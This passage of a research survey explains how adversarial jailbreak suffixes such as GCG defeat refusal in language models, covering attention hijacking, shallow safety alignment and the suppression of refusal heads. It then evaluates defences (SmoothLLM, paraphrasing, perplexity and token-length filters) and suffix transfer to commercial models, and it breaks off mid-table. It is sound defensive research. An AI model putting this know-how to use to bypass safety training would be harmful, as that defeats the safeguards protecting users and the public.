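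Arditi and colleagues examined the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction on harmful requests. These heads normally give much of their attention to the request. When the adversarial suffix was present, their attention shifted from the request to the suffix, which the researchers describe as attention being "hijacked", and they contributed much less to the refusal direction.

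This suggests that the attention heads that would pass on the signs of a harmful request draw on the suffix instead. But the researchers studied one suffix on one model, and they say their work is not a comprehensive explanation.

### Where the suffix has its effect

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif tested the idea on many more suffixes. They paired each of the 1,200 suffixes they had made for Gemma 2 2B with each of 741 harmful requests, giving nearly 900,000 prompts. A classifier scored each reply from 0 to 1, and they counted a score of at least 0.65 as a success. Although each suffix had been made using only one request, most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

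To find out how a suffix affects the reply, researchers took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention so that tokens in one chosen part of the text could not draw on the suffix directly. The model could still read the whole prompt. The researchers then counted how many of the jailbreaks failed.

Blocking the suffix's connections to the final template markers made nearly all of the jailbreaks fail, while blocking its connections to other parts of the text, such as the opening of the reply, made only some fail. The suffix therefore has most of its effect through the few tokens between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply.

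A suffix does more than produce the first few words of the reply. GCG selects suffixes that make an agreeing opening likely, so blocking the connection might have stopped the jailbreaks only by preventing that opening. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this by writing the start of the reply themselves. When they supplied only a first word such as "Sure", nearly all the jailbreaks still failed with the connection blocked. When they supplied a whole agreeing phrase, most of the suffixes still failed more than 60% of the time with the connection blocked. The suffixes also made these supplied openings more effective than meaningless text of the same kind did.

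Blocking the connection showed that the jailbreaks need it, so the researchers next tested whether the connection is enough to make a jailbreak work. They made 300 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in each pair contained the same request, but one had a suffix that worked and the other had a suffix that failed. The researchers recorded what the attention heads added to the template markers in the successful prompt, then copied those numbers into the model's processing of the failed one. In most cases the model then gave a harmful answer, even though the text of the failed prompt hadn't changed. Also copying the numbers for the first few tokens of the reply raised the success rate slightly, and copying more added little.

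The copied numbers include information the markers received from the whole successful prompt, not only from its suffix. Both prompts in a pair contained the same request, so the suffix is the most likely source of the difference, but this experiment doesn't isolate the suffix's effect as cleanly as the blocking experiment does.

### How much of the signal comes from the suffix

A successful suffix could act through a faint but well-aimed signal, or it could drown out everything else. To tell these apart, Ben-Tov and colleagues defined a dominance score. At the last template marker, the attention heads in a layer add a row of numbers to the marker's activations. That row is a sum of contributions from every earlier part of the text, and the score measures how much of it comes from one part:

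dominance of the suffix = (suffix's contribution · total) ÷ (total · total)

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose the total is (3, 4), of which the suffix contributes (2, 3.5) and the rest of the text (1, 0.5). The suffix's dominance is (3 × 2 + 4 × 3.5) ÷ 25 = 0.8, and that of the rest of the text is 0.2. The scores of all the parts add up to 1. Attention weights alone are a less complete measure, since a token can have a large weight and still contribute very little.

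In one example, researchers compared a request followed by exclamation marks with the same request followed by a successful GCG suffix. The suffix supplied most of the signal in the later layers, while the request's share shrank from an early layer on.

On 30 harmful requests, they then compared GCG suffixes with five other kinds of added text: random characters or words, irrelevant facts, instructions about style, forceful demands to begin with a greeting, and hand-written demands for agreement and cooperation. Averaged over the upper half of the layers, GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of the other kinds. The hand-written demands also had much lower dominance, although they too tell the model how to begin.

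High dominance does not guarantee success, and the scores of failed GCG prompts varied widely. The score measures only how much the suffix contributes to the total signal, so a suffix could presumably dominate that signal without moving it towards agreement.

### Why some suffixes work on many requests

If the suffix supplies most of the information that reaches the end of the prompt, the request before it should matter less, which may explain why one suffix works on many requests. The model can still answer the specific request, because each new token of the reply can draw on it directly.

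To test this, Ben-Tov and colleagues took 350 of the suffixes and averaged each one's dominance over a set of harmful requests. They compared this average with the share of all 741 requests on which the suffix worked, using rank correlation, which is 1 if both measures put the suffixes in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was highest in the later middle layers, reaching 0.55 in layer 20 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). There was no correlation in the first and last layers.

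The most universal suffixes, those that work on the most requests, consistently had very high dominance. But the correlation between universality and dominance is only moderate (0.55), so suffixes with similar dominance can still differ a good deal in universality.

The researchers repeated the comparison using only prompts that the model had refused, to check whether dominance was high simply because the jailbreak had worked. More universal suffixes still tended to have higher dominance. The pattern also appeared when they used just one request to measure dominance, and when they tested a small Qwen2.5 model.

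The researchers weakened the suffix's dominance to test more directly whether strong dominance makes a suffix universal, which a correlation can't show. Of all the attention connections from the user's message to the final template markers, they reduced the 1% with the largest weights to a tenth of their strength. This didn't require knowing whether the message contained a suffix, or where. They tested the method on 1,500 GCG prompts.

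| Model | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.0% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.7% |

The starting rates are equal because of how the researchers chose the prompts, so they don't show that the models were equally easy to attack. Success fell by more than half on all three models, while scores on two tests of ordinary ability fell by about 2 percentage points at most. A small number of unusually strong connections therefore accounts for much of the attacks' success. However, the prompts came from ordinary GCG searches, so the test provides little evidence about attacks that rely on something else.

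### Why the start of the reply matters so much

Suffixes act at the template markers, which come immediately before the reply. Qi and colleagues found that the first few tokens of the reply are where a chat model differs most from the base model it was trained from. They call this shallow safety alignment.

They measured the difference by giving both versions of a model the same harmful requests and the same harmful answers, one token at a time. At each position they compared the two sets of predictions for the next token:

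difference = sum over all possible tokens of P(chat model) × log[P(chat model) ÷ P(untrained model)]

Once a harmful answer had begun, the chat model's predictions of the continuation differed only slightly from those of the model before chat training. The measure of this difference is 0 when the predictions are identical.

Besides the lack of examples that start to comply and then refuse, Qi and colleagues point to training that works by comparing replies. If a model already begins nearly every reply to a harmful request with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening during this training, so it gets almost no correction for what it would write after one.

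Later training can undo refusal in the same place, the first few tokens of the answer. Six updates on harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and changed its predictions for those tokens the most.

If refusal depends heavily on the opening words of the response, that helps explain how a short suffix can have such a large effect. The suffix has to change only the few activations that determine those words, and the model then complies largely because it tends to continue a text as it began.

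Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, tested how strong that tendency is without using a suffix. Kwon made four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters begin their replies with a short agreeing phrase. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had refused all 100 harmful requests, now refused 3. Kwon then added a direction associated with harmful requests to the activations at different points early in the reply, to see whether refusal would return.

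| Where Kwon added the direction | Replies that refused |
|---|---|
| First half of the stretch | 42% |
| Second half | 6% |
| First token only | 9% |
| Whole stretch | 41% |

The decision therefore depends on more than one token early in the reply. In a similar test, a random change of the same size brought back refusal in only about 14% of replies, so most of the effect came from the direction itself.

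Kwon also blocked attention from the early reply to the agreeing phrase in a model that had no safety training. This cut the share of continuations with harmful content from 64% to 25%, while blocking the same amount of attention to other text left it at 64%. So the phrase made harmful content more likely even without refusals to overcome. Kwon concludes that it works mainly through the model's ordinary tendency to continue text, rather than by switching off a safety mechanism.

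Two later studies suggest that a model can still refuse after the opening of its reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports a clear internal sign of harm when the markers that normally open an assistant's turn are inserted into the middle of a harmful reply, and a much weaker sign at the reply's ordinary tokens. A model can thus have information that would support a refusal and still continue the reply.

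Safety training can also affect later parts of the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a method that presents safety examples in stages. Over the whole reply, it reduced the probability of unsafe text about three times as strongly as standard preference training did. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, its average effect was 9.0 on the study's scale, compared with 3.3 for standard training. Models trained this way also better resisted attacks that supply the start of the reply, as one would expect if shallow training were part of the problem.

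### Does the model still register the harm?

A suffix might hide the harmful nature of a request, or it might keep the model from refusing a request that it still represents as harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) supports the second possibility for some jailbreaks. The study measured two signals in the model's activations, one for whether a request is harmful and one for whether the model will refuse it. Several kinds of jailbreak weakened the refusal signal, but in some cases the harmfulness signal still marked the request as harmful. With prompts that tried to persuade the model, the harmfulness signal sometimes marked a harmful request as harmless.

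*HARC* (2026) found a similar separation between the directions for harmfulness and refusal in Llama 3.1 8B. The two directions diverged most in the late layers, and the same structure appeared in five model families. When two directions are nearly at right angles, an activation can move far along one and barely change along the other. The study suggests that some jailbreaks exploit this separation.

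In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) traced the separation to individual attention heads. They began with about 10,000 attack prompts from several methods, including GCG, and kept only those that turned a refusal into a harmful answer. This left 378 prompts for Llama 2 7B and 176 for Llama 3 8B.

In each model, about 20 heads, most of them in the first four layers, contributed much less to the refusal direction under attack than they did for an ordinary harmful request. A similar number of heads, mainly in the middle layers, responded even more strongly under attack. The researchers then divided each head's response among the tokens of the prompt. The request affected both groups in much the same way, but the attack text pushed them in opposite directions.

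Yin and colleagues tested whether the suppressed heads mattered by weakening those heads' contribution to refusal while the model read ordinary harmful requests. Weakening eight heads raised the rate of harmful answers from about 0% to 95.0% on Llama 3 8B and 81.6% on Llama 2 7B. Weakening about 20 randomly chosen heads gave rates of only 4.0% and 10.2%. A jailbreak could therefore succeed by suppressing a few heads, although the researchers don't claim that every real attack works this way.

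The remaining signals of harm, which they call robust, also weaken under attack but are still usable. In the middle layers of Llama 2, the heads' average response fell from 0.397 on plain harmful requests to 0.222 under attack, a drop of 44%. On Llama 3 it fell by 28%.

This only partly agrees with the experiment on Qwen 1.8B, where one suffix reduced the refusal signal to the level seen with harmless requests. The two studies used different models and attacks, and one measured activations at the last token while the other measured the output of individual attention heads. A signal can remain in some heads even if the sum of all contributions points in a different direction.

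Results also differ on where the important heads are. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026), which treats suffixes and supplied openings as a contest between continuing a text and refusing, identifies a small group in the middle-to-late layers. The most suppressed heads in Llama, however, were in the earliest layers. Both results could be right if early heads start a change that later heads turn into an agreeing reply, but neither shows that this happens.

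Describing refusal as a single direction may also be too simple. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) describes it as a trajectory through the model's calculation, not one fixed direction. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to have several refusal directions. In a Llama 3 8B model trained this way, jailbreaks weakened five of these directions by 10% to 58% but did not suppress them all at once. Refusal may therefore be easy to defeat in ordinary models partly because it depends on so few signals.

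### One mechanism or many?

Most of the detailed evidence about attention concerns GCG. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) asked whether different kinds of jailbreak leave a common trace. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and collected 10,800 attempts. The methods included adversarial suffixes, role-play, altered spelling and instructions on how to begin the reply. They tested the prompts on five open-weight models with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters.

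They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed from the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. When the training examples included every attack method, the probes were right more than 80% of the time on three models and at least 70% on the other two, compared with 50% for guessing. The activations therefore contain information about the outcome before the model starts its response.

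The probes did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of attack. The researchers left out one of the ten most successful methods at a time, trained the probes on the rest and tested them on the missing one. On four of the models, average accuracy ranged from 41% to 64%, depending on the model and the type of probe, and some results were worse than guessing. The average stayed between 74% and 79% only on Ministral 8B, which Kirch and colleagues describe as having no explicit safety training.

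If all jailbreaks worked by producing the same simple change at the last token, a probe trained on nine or more successful methods should usually recognize another. The poor results are therefore good evidence that jailbreaks don't all share one easily detected mechanism. This is consistent with the findings about GCG, because a mechanism can be common to one family of attacks and absent from others. The lower dominance of hand-written jailbreaks also suggests that mechanisms differ between families.

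This result is limited, however, because a probe can learn signs of a particular method, such as misspelled words, instead of what makes the method work. It would then fail on a new method even if both methods eventually disrupted refusal in the same way. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a universal feature their probes could not detect.

The probes captured something that affects behaviour, even though they did not work as a general detector. Shifting the activations in the direction that the best type of probe associated with failed jailbreaks reduced harmful answers to plain requests from 21.0% to 4.8%, averaged over the five models. Ordinary safety training on the same examples reduced them to 11.8%.

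### Larger and newer models

The main experiments on suffixes used small models released in 2023 and 2024. The original attention study used one with 1.8 billion parameters, and most of the work on dominance used one with 2 billion. Researchers have found the refusal direction in a broader range of models, including some with up to 72 billion parameters, but this does not show that suffixes suppress it in the same way in large models.

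Yin and colleagues also ran the most relevant test on a larger model, Llama 3 70B, released in 2024. Of about 10,000 attack prompts, only 40 turned a refusal into a harmful answer. The pattern was similar, with suppressed heads in the early layers and stronger responses in the middle ones. But there were 62 suppressed heads instead of 21, and weakening eight of them had almost no effect. The researchers had to weaken about 40 to match the success rate that weakening eight had produced on the 8-billion-parameter model.

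That may mean refusal is spread more widely in larger models, which would make it harder for a short string to suppress. The result is tentative because there were only 40 successful attacks and 50 requests in the second test. It also comes from a mixture of attack methods, so it does not show how much a GCG suffix would dominate the last template markers of a 70-billion-parameter model.

Newer models raise a further question about what the refusal direction represents, because removing it affects more than refusal. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) tested whether models can detect that someone else wrote the opening of their reply. The six models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, were more likely to claim that they had intended a reply if they had written all of it themselves. Removing the refusal direction reduced this difference, but on four models with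 8 to 14 billion parameters, removing random directions reduced it too. On Gemma 3 27B, the effect was more specific to the refusal direction. Removing that direction cut the difference to 2.4 percentage points, while removing a random one left it at 17.6 on average.

Kwon's experiments with supplied openings included two models above 4 billion parameters. Refusals fell from 98% to 24% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 15% on the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium. Both models lost more than three-quarters of their refusals, though most of the smaller models lost an even larger share. Outside researchers can measure refusals in closed commercial models but not activations, so they cannot check whether a suffix that works on one of these models does so through the same internal mechanism.

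## Why does the exact wording matter, and can defenders use that?

Changing a few characters in an adversarial suffix usually stops it from working. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) measured this on suffixes that GCG had made for Vicuna and Llama 2. Unaltered, the suffixes worked on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% of requests to Llama 2. The researchers then altered each suffix at random by inserting characters, replacing scattered characters or replacing a run of neighbouring ones. Altering 5% of the characters generally cut the success rate by at least half, and with some kinds of edit, altering 10% brought it below 1%. The Llama 2 suffixes averaged 95 characters, so 10% is nine or ten characters.

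### One character, several tokens

Ten characters may not sound like much, but the model receives tokens, and one edit can alter more than one of those. In GPT-4o's tokenizer, for example, the typo "doctro" replaces the single token for "doctor" with two others and moves every later token along by one place. Now suppose that a suffix has 20 tokens of five characters each, and that every character has a 10% chance of changing. The number of tokens with at least one altered character is, on average,

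20 × (1 − 0.9⁵) ≈ 8

A model can often work out what "doctro" means from the rest of the sentence, but a suffix provides much less context for working out a changed token. GCG tested each token only alongside the tokens that surrounded it during the search. Changing eight tokens produces a string the search never tested, and most untested strings don't jailbreak the model. Some tokens may be padding, but when eight change at once, at least one of them is likely to matter. The search also fits the string to one exact set of parameters, so retraining the model can stop the suffix from working too.

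Damaging characters changes both the text and the tokens. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) kept every letter and changed only the tokens. They made the tokenizer skip 40% of its merges at random, so "studying" might become "study" and "ing". The success rate of GCG suffixes fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, another open-weight model.

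The exact tokens therefore matter even when the text is identical. But about half of the attacks still worked, so the suffixes didn't depend entirely on one way of dividing the text into tokens. The new divisions also weakened refusal slightly, raising Vicuna's rate of harmful answers without any suffix from 6% to 11%. On a third model, Falcon, the suffixes did no worse after the change. That is weak evidence about whether the suffixes are brittle, since Falcon answered 78% of the harmful requests with no suffix.

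### Ordinary prompts are sensitive too

Harmless prompts can also depend on details that ought not to matter. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, took 53 multiple-choice and classification tasks and presented each in ten equivalent formats. The wording stayed the same, and only things like punctuation, spacing, capital letters and the numbering of options changed. For each task they calculated

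spread = accuracy with the best format − accuracy with the worst format

The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76, on Llama 2-13B. Some of the most striking cases involved a single change. These are from Llama 2-7B:

| Change to the format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Colons after "passage" and "answer" become spaces | 4.3% | 82.6% |
| A space added after each double colon | 7.6% | 63.8% |
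| "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" put in small letters | 61.4% | 71.4% |
| "Passage" and "Answer" put in capitals | 37.2% | 44.1% |

The researchers picked these examples for their large effects, and most single changes had smaller ones. When they sampled changes at random, 11% moved accuracy by at least 5 points. The share rose to 24% under stricter marking, which required the reply to begin with the expected answer.

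The effect of a change was also hard to predict. Capital letters helped on one task in the table and hurt on another. Sclar and colleagues looked at chains of three formats, each one change away from the last, and found that accuracy rose twice or fell twice in about a third of them, as would be expected if the formats were in random order. So the effect of a colon or a space seems to depend on the rest of the format, even though nobody had tuned these formats to work as a unit. The effect of a token in a suffix depends on its neighbours in much the same way.

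Newer studies report similar sensitivity. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the character that separates worked examples in a prompt can shift accuracy by 30 points. According to a review in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), models trained to follow instructions still do consistently worse on valid phrasings they have not seen before. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) compared 140,000 replies from four models on seven tasks and found that some models were far more sensitive than others. It also found that much of the difference in accuracy came from whether the marking program could read the answer. Some of the apparent loss of ability may therefore come from answers in an unexpected layout.

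Language models are thus sensitive to the form of prompts in general, including jailbreaks. After a small change, an ordinary prompt usually loses only a few points of accuracy because its meaning survives, while an adversarial suffix often loses nearly all its effect. Public jailbreaks consist mostly of readable sentences, so we would expect them to behave more like ordinary prompts, and Shen and colleagues added typos to such jailbreaks without disabling them.

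### A vote among damaged copies

Robey and colleagues used the brittleness of suffixes to build a defence called SmoothLLM. It makes several copies of each incoming prompt and randomly alters a fixed share of the characters in each copy. The changes can fall anywhere in the prompt, because the defender doesn't know whether it contains a suffix or where. The model answers every copy, and a checker labels each reply as harmful or harmless. The user gets one of the replies with the majority label.

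The vote matters because a single damaged copy may still contain a working attack. Let α be the probability that the damage stops the attack in one copy. If the copies are independent, the probability that at least two of three copies fail is

α³ + 3α²(1 − α)

If each damaged copy has an 80% chance (α) of stopping the attack, a majority vote of three copies stops it about 90% of the time. A vote of ten copies, with ties counted in the defender's favour, stops it over 99% of the time. But voting makes the more common outcome even more likely. If α is only 20%, as it might be for an attack that survives most typos, three copies stop it 10% of the time and ten copies stop it 3% of the time, which is worse than using a single damaged copy.

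For GCG suffixes, α is high. With two copies and 10% of the characters altered, the attack success rate on Vicuna fell from 98% to between 14% and 40%, depending on the kind of edit. On Llama 2, it fell from 52% to between 3% and 11%. With more than six copies and scattered replacements, the rate fell below 1% on both models.

Altering characters in every prompt also makes the model less accurate for ordinary users. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense, altering 5% of the characters and using 20 copies lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3% and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9%. Each question also took 20 runs of the model instead of one. Robey and colleagues point out that the attacker still does far more work, because GCG needs about 256,000 queries to make one suffix. But the attacker can reuse that suffix, while the defender has to do the extra runs for every prompt from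 every user.

Altering more of a prompt does not always protect the model better. When the researchers altered 20% of the characters and used few copies, the attack's measured success rate sometimes went up. The model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words and symbols, and some judges count such a reply as a jailbreak because it isn't a refusal.

Readable attacks hold up better against character edits. Robey and colleagues tested PAIR, in which a language model keeps rewriting a request until the target complies. SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5, but only halved it on Vicuna and GPT-4. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) similarly reports that character edits stop GCG and give moderate protection against PAIR, but degrade normal performance too much. It proposes changing the prompt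 in ways that preserve its meaning.

Jain and colleagues tried one such alteration, having ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before the model received it. The success rate of GCG suffixes fell from 79% to 5% on Vicuna and from 96% to 33% on Guanaco, about the same as with no suffix. In most cases ChatGPT reworded the request and left out the suffix, so paraphrasing mostly removed the attack rather than damaging it. It also reduced performance on ordinary instructions by roughly 10% to 15%.

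### Filters for improbable text

A defender can also check a prompt for signs of an attack without changing it. A perplexity filter uses a language model to score the incoming text and flags anything above a threshold. The score works like the one Boreiko and colleagues calculated from token pairs, except that each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it. If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. Alon and Kamfonas found in a 2023 study that nearly 90% of GCG strings score above 1,000.

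Jain and colleagues set their threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in their test set, so that only an added suffix would trigger the filter. A second version scored the text in stretches of ten tokens, because a long ordinary passage can hide a short odd one. Across five open-weight models, at most 1% of the prompts with GCG suffixes passed the first filter, and none passed the second.

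They then ran both filters on ordinary instructions. The first flagged an average of 6.3% and the second 8.9%, and on Guanaco the second flagged 16%. At these rates, most flagged prompts are harmless when attacks are rare. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 contains a suffix, and that a filter catches every suffix but also flags 9% of ordinary prompts. It would flag the one attack and about 90 harmless prompts. Jain and colleagues conclude that rejecting every flagged prompt would be untenable, and suggest passing flagged prompts to other defences instead.

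Language models assign low probability to many kinds of harmless text. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which concerns hostile instructions hidden in material such as emails, warns that code, web addresses and mathematics can cause false alarms. Typing errors and languages that were scarce in the scoring model's training text can also raise perplexity. The study's filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable tokens but poorly against one that produced readable text.

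### Counting characters per token

*Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) describes a newer filter that doesn't need a second language model. The filter relies on tokenizers splitting unfamiliar strings into short pieces, which should give encoded text fewer characters per token than plain text.

Their example is a passage from Martin Luther King's most famous speech. They encoded it with a Caesar cipher, which moves each letter three places along the alphabet, so that "I have a dream" becomes "L kdyh d guhdp". Both versions have 613 characters. GPT-4o's tokenizer turns the plain one into 128 tokens and the encoded one into 294:

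plain: 613 ÷ 128 ≈ 4.8 characters per token

encoded: 613 ÷ 294 ≈ 2.1 characters per token

The threshold for this tokenizer is 2.92, so the filter passes the first version and flags the second.

Zychlinski and Kainan tested about 20,000 English prompts, each in its plain form and in five disguises: the Caesar cipher, Base64, binary code, reversed text and look-alike digits in place of letters. With four tokenizers, the filter sorted plain from disguised text with 99.1% to 99.9% accuracy. They don't give a separate false-alarm rate, but accuracy with GPT-4o's tokenizer was 99.6% for four of the disguises. If each of those comparisons used equal numbers of plain and disguised prompts, as the data suggest, the filter wrongly flagged at most about 0.9% of the plain prompts.

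That is far better than the perplexity filters did, but the test was easier. The researchers tuned each threshold on the same prompts they used to report accuracy, and the plain prompts were all in English. Chinese and Arabic also have few characters per token, so the filter mistakes them for encoded text. The researchers propose running a second tokenizer, GPT-2's, which breaks up those scripts in a recognizable way. In partly encoded prompts, the plain text raises the average number of characters per token, so they check those prompts a few tokens at a time.

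Typing errors are more likely to cause false alarms when the text being checked is short. The Llama 3.2 tokenizer splits "doctro" into three tokens, which gives two characters per token, well below that tokenizer's threshold of 2.71. One typo hardly changes the average of a long message, but it could noticeably lower the average of a five-token stretch. Code may also cause false alarms because it is full of brackets and short symbols.

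The filter may also miss adversarial suffixes, which Zychlinski and Kainan did not test. GCG builds a suffix from whole vocabulary entries, many of them long. If Robey and colleagues' 95-character suffixes for Llama 2 had the usual 20 tokens, they averaged 4.75 characters per token, almost the same as the speech. This is a rough estimate, since another tokenizer would divide them differently, but it suggests that the two filters detect different kinds of unusual text. The perplexity filter seems to have the opposite weakness, since perplexity alone did not clearly separate encoded prompts from plain ones in Zychlinski and Kainan's comparison.

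### Attacks that don't look odd

Attackers can adapt to a defence they know about, for instance by making their search favour more ordinary-looking text. When Jain and colleagues tried this in 2023, the suffixes soon worked less well than the harmful request alone, but the researchers cautioned that search methods might improve. Boreiko and colleagues later found that most successful attacks survived a lenient limit on strangeness, but a strict limit sharply weakened an attack on Llama 2-7B. Robey and colleagues designed an attack against SmoothLLM and found it no stronger than the usual kind. But they had to aim it at a stand-in for the defence, so a more direct attack might do better.

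An attacker can also avoid odd text altogether. In *SoK*, a comparison of safeguards for language models, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) say perplexity filters work only against attacks with unreadable suffixes. They say that altering a prompt and comparing the replies is particularly effective against sophisticated attacks but takes a lot of computation.

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) reports less encouraging results. It tested 100 readable jailbreak prompts, most of them from public sources, on six recent open-weight models with 14 billion to 35 billion parameters. SmoothLLM ran with ten copies of each prompt and 10% of the characters altered in each copy. A classifier judged the replies, and people checked a sample of its decisions.

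| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 49% | 52% |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 38% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 13.3% | 15.2% | 11.5% |

Neither SmoothLLM nor the perplexity filter made much difference on average, as Pratap and colleagues had predicted before they looked at the results. SmoothLLM relies on a few changed characters breaking the attack, but a role-play scenario still means the same thing with a few typos in it. The perplexity filter relies on attacks looking improbable, but these were fluent prose. It flagged nothing in 3,000 checks at five thresholds.

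Pratap and colleagues also argue that defences can make a model less safe, citing the rise from 24% to 38% on Phi-4 under SmoothLLM. The last column of the table weakens that argument, because Phi-4's rate fell by 13 points with a filter that flagged nothing. The filter can't have caused that fall. Something else must have, perhaps chance differences between replies, and it could also explain most of the 14-point rise. The results are good evidence that these defences don't stop readable jailbreaks, but weak evidence that they make a model less safe.

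Results varied much more between models than between defences. Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts with no defence in place, while Granite 4.1 answered about half of them with either defence.

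## How far do the strings transfer from one model to another?

The choice of model matters even more when an attacker makes a string on one model and tries it on another. In 2023, a few suffixes made on small open-weight models worked on commercial models from three companies, and this became the best-known finding about adversarial suffixes. Later tests found much less transfer. Most of the evidence on recent commercial models concerns attacks in readable language, which may transfer differently.

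### The first results

Zou and colleagues made three suffixes, two from separate searches on Vicuna models and one from a search that also used Guanaco. They joined the three to make a fourth. They then tested the suffixes on five commercial models with 388 harmful requests that the searches had not used.

| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
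| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| A plain instruction to begin with agreement | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Vicuna suffix (better of two) | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Success if any of the four suffixes worked | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

People also cite other figures from the same paper. Its introduction gives success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a later passage gives 87.9% and 53.6%. The figures in the table are easier to interpret because the paper explains how they were counted.

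Without combining suffixes, the best results were 47.4% on GPT-3.5 and 34.5% on GPT-4, and they came from different suffixes. Adding Guanaco to the search improved the result on GPT-3.5 but not on GPT-4, and raised it on Claude 1 from almost zero to 37.6%. Even in this first experiment, success depended on which suffix was used against which model.

The rows without a suffix show how much of each rate can be attributed to the suffix. GPT-3.5 answered very few of the bare requests, so nearly all of the 47.4% is a gain over that baseline. GPT-4 answered 8.0% of the bare requests, and 13.1% when a plain instruction told it to begin by agreeing. The best suffix raised GPT-4's rate about 21 percentage points above that 13.1%.

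The last row is higher because different suffixes work on different requests. Suppose one suffix works on the first four of ten requests, and another works on the fourth, fifth and sixth. Their individual success rates are 40% and 30%, but at least one of them works on six requests, so the combined rate is 60%. The combined rate is a fair measure of what someone with all the suffixes could achieve.

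The attack also had more chances to succeed on PaLM-2, a Google model. Its replies varied from one try to the next, so Zou and colleagues checked eight replies and counted a success if any of them complied. If each reply had a 5% chance of complying, about 34% of requests would succeed under this rule, which is close to the rates for single suffixes in the table. With four suffixes, a request could have up to 32 chances.

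The suffixes worked poorly on Claude 2 under every counting rule. The 2.1% success rate is about eight of the 388 requests. Zou and colleagues suspected that a filter in Claude's chat interface blocked some requests before the model could answer, which may partly explain the low rate.

They also tested open-weight models and reported success rates close to 100% on several that they had not used in the search. One was Pythia-12B, which has no safety training. Simply instructing that model to begin with agreement also worked nearly every time. Its high rate is therefore weak evidence of transfer, since a suffix's ability to overcome refusals can be tested only on a model that refuses.

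### Thirteen open models

Meade and colleagues tested whether suffixes transfer to open models more generally. They used GCG to make three suffixes for each of three model combinations from the original experiments, and tried them on 13 open models. Six of these models, two each from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling families, had undergone preference optimization as part of their safety training. The other seven had learned mainly from example replies.

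For each suffix they calculated

gain = attack success rate with the suffix − attack success rate without it

and counted a negative gain as zero. Some suffixes transferred to MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, neither of which had been through preference optimization. Transfer to the six preference-trained models was particularly poor. On Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one of the Starling models, the average gain was zero. Because negative gains counted as zero, an average of zero means that none of the suffixes in it raised the success rate at all.

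The type of training does not explain every result, because the suffixes also failed on OpenChat-3.5-7B, which the researchers did not class as preference-trained. Still, when they tried suffixes from 21 models and combinations of models, even those from the best source barely transferred to Llama-2-7B-Chat.

Using a preference-trained model as the source did not help. Suffixes made on Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on Llama-2-13B-Chat, and vice versa, even though the two models are from the same family. These failures are limited evidence against transfer, because many of the suffixes, including those made on the 13-billion-parameter model, barely worked on the model they were made for. When the researchers searched on both Llama 2 models at once, two of the three suffixes got no harmful answers from either.

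The same problem affects newer models. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports that GCG succeeded on 5% of requests when researchers ran it directly on Llama-3-8B, compared with 77% on a Mistral model. An attacker starting from Llama-3-8B would have few working suffixes to try on other models.

### Why the two studies disagree

Meade and colleagues could reproduce part of the earlier work. When they used the same kind of requests and the same check for refusal phrases, they got similar results on four open models, with higher success on some of them. They also found transfer to GPT-3.5, but little to GPT-4. The disagreement therefore probably doesn't come from a faulty version of GCG. The two studies differed in several other ways:

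| | Zou and colleagues | Meade and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
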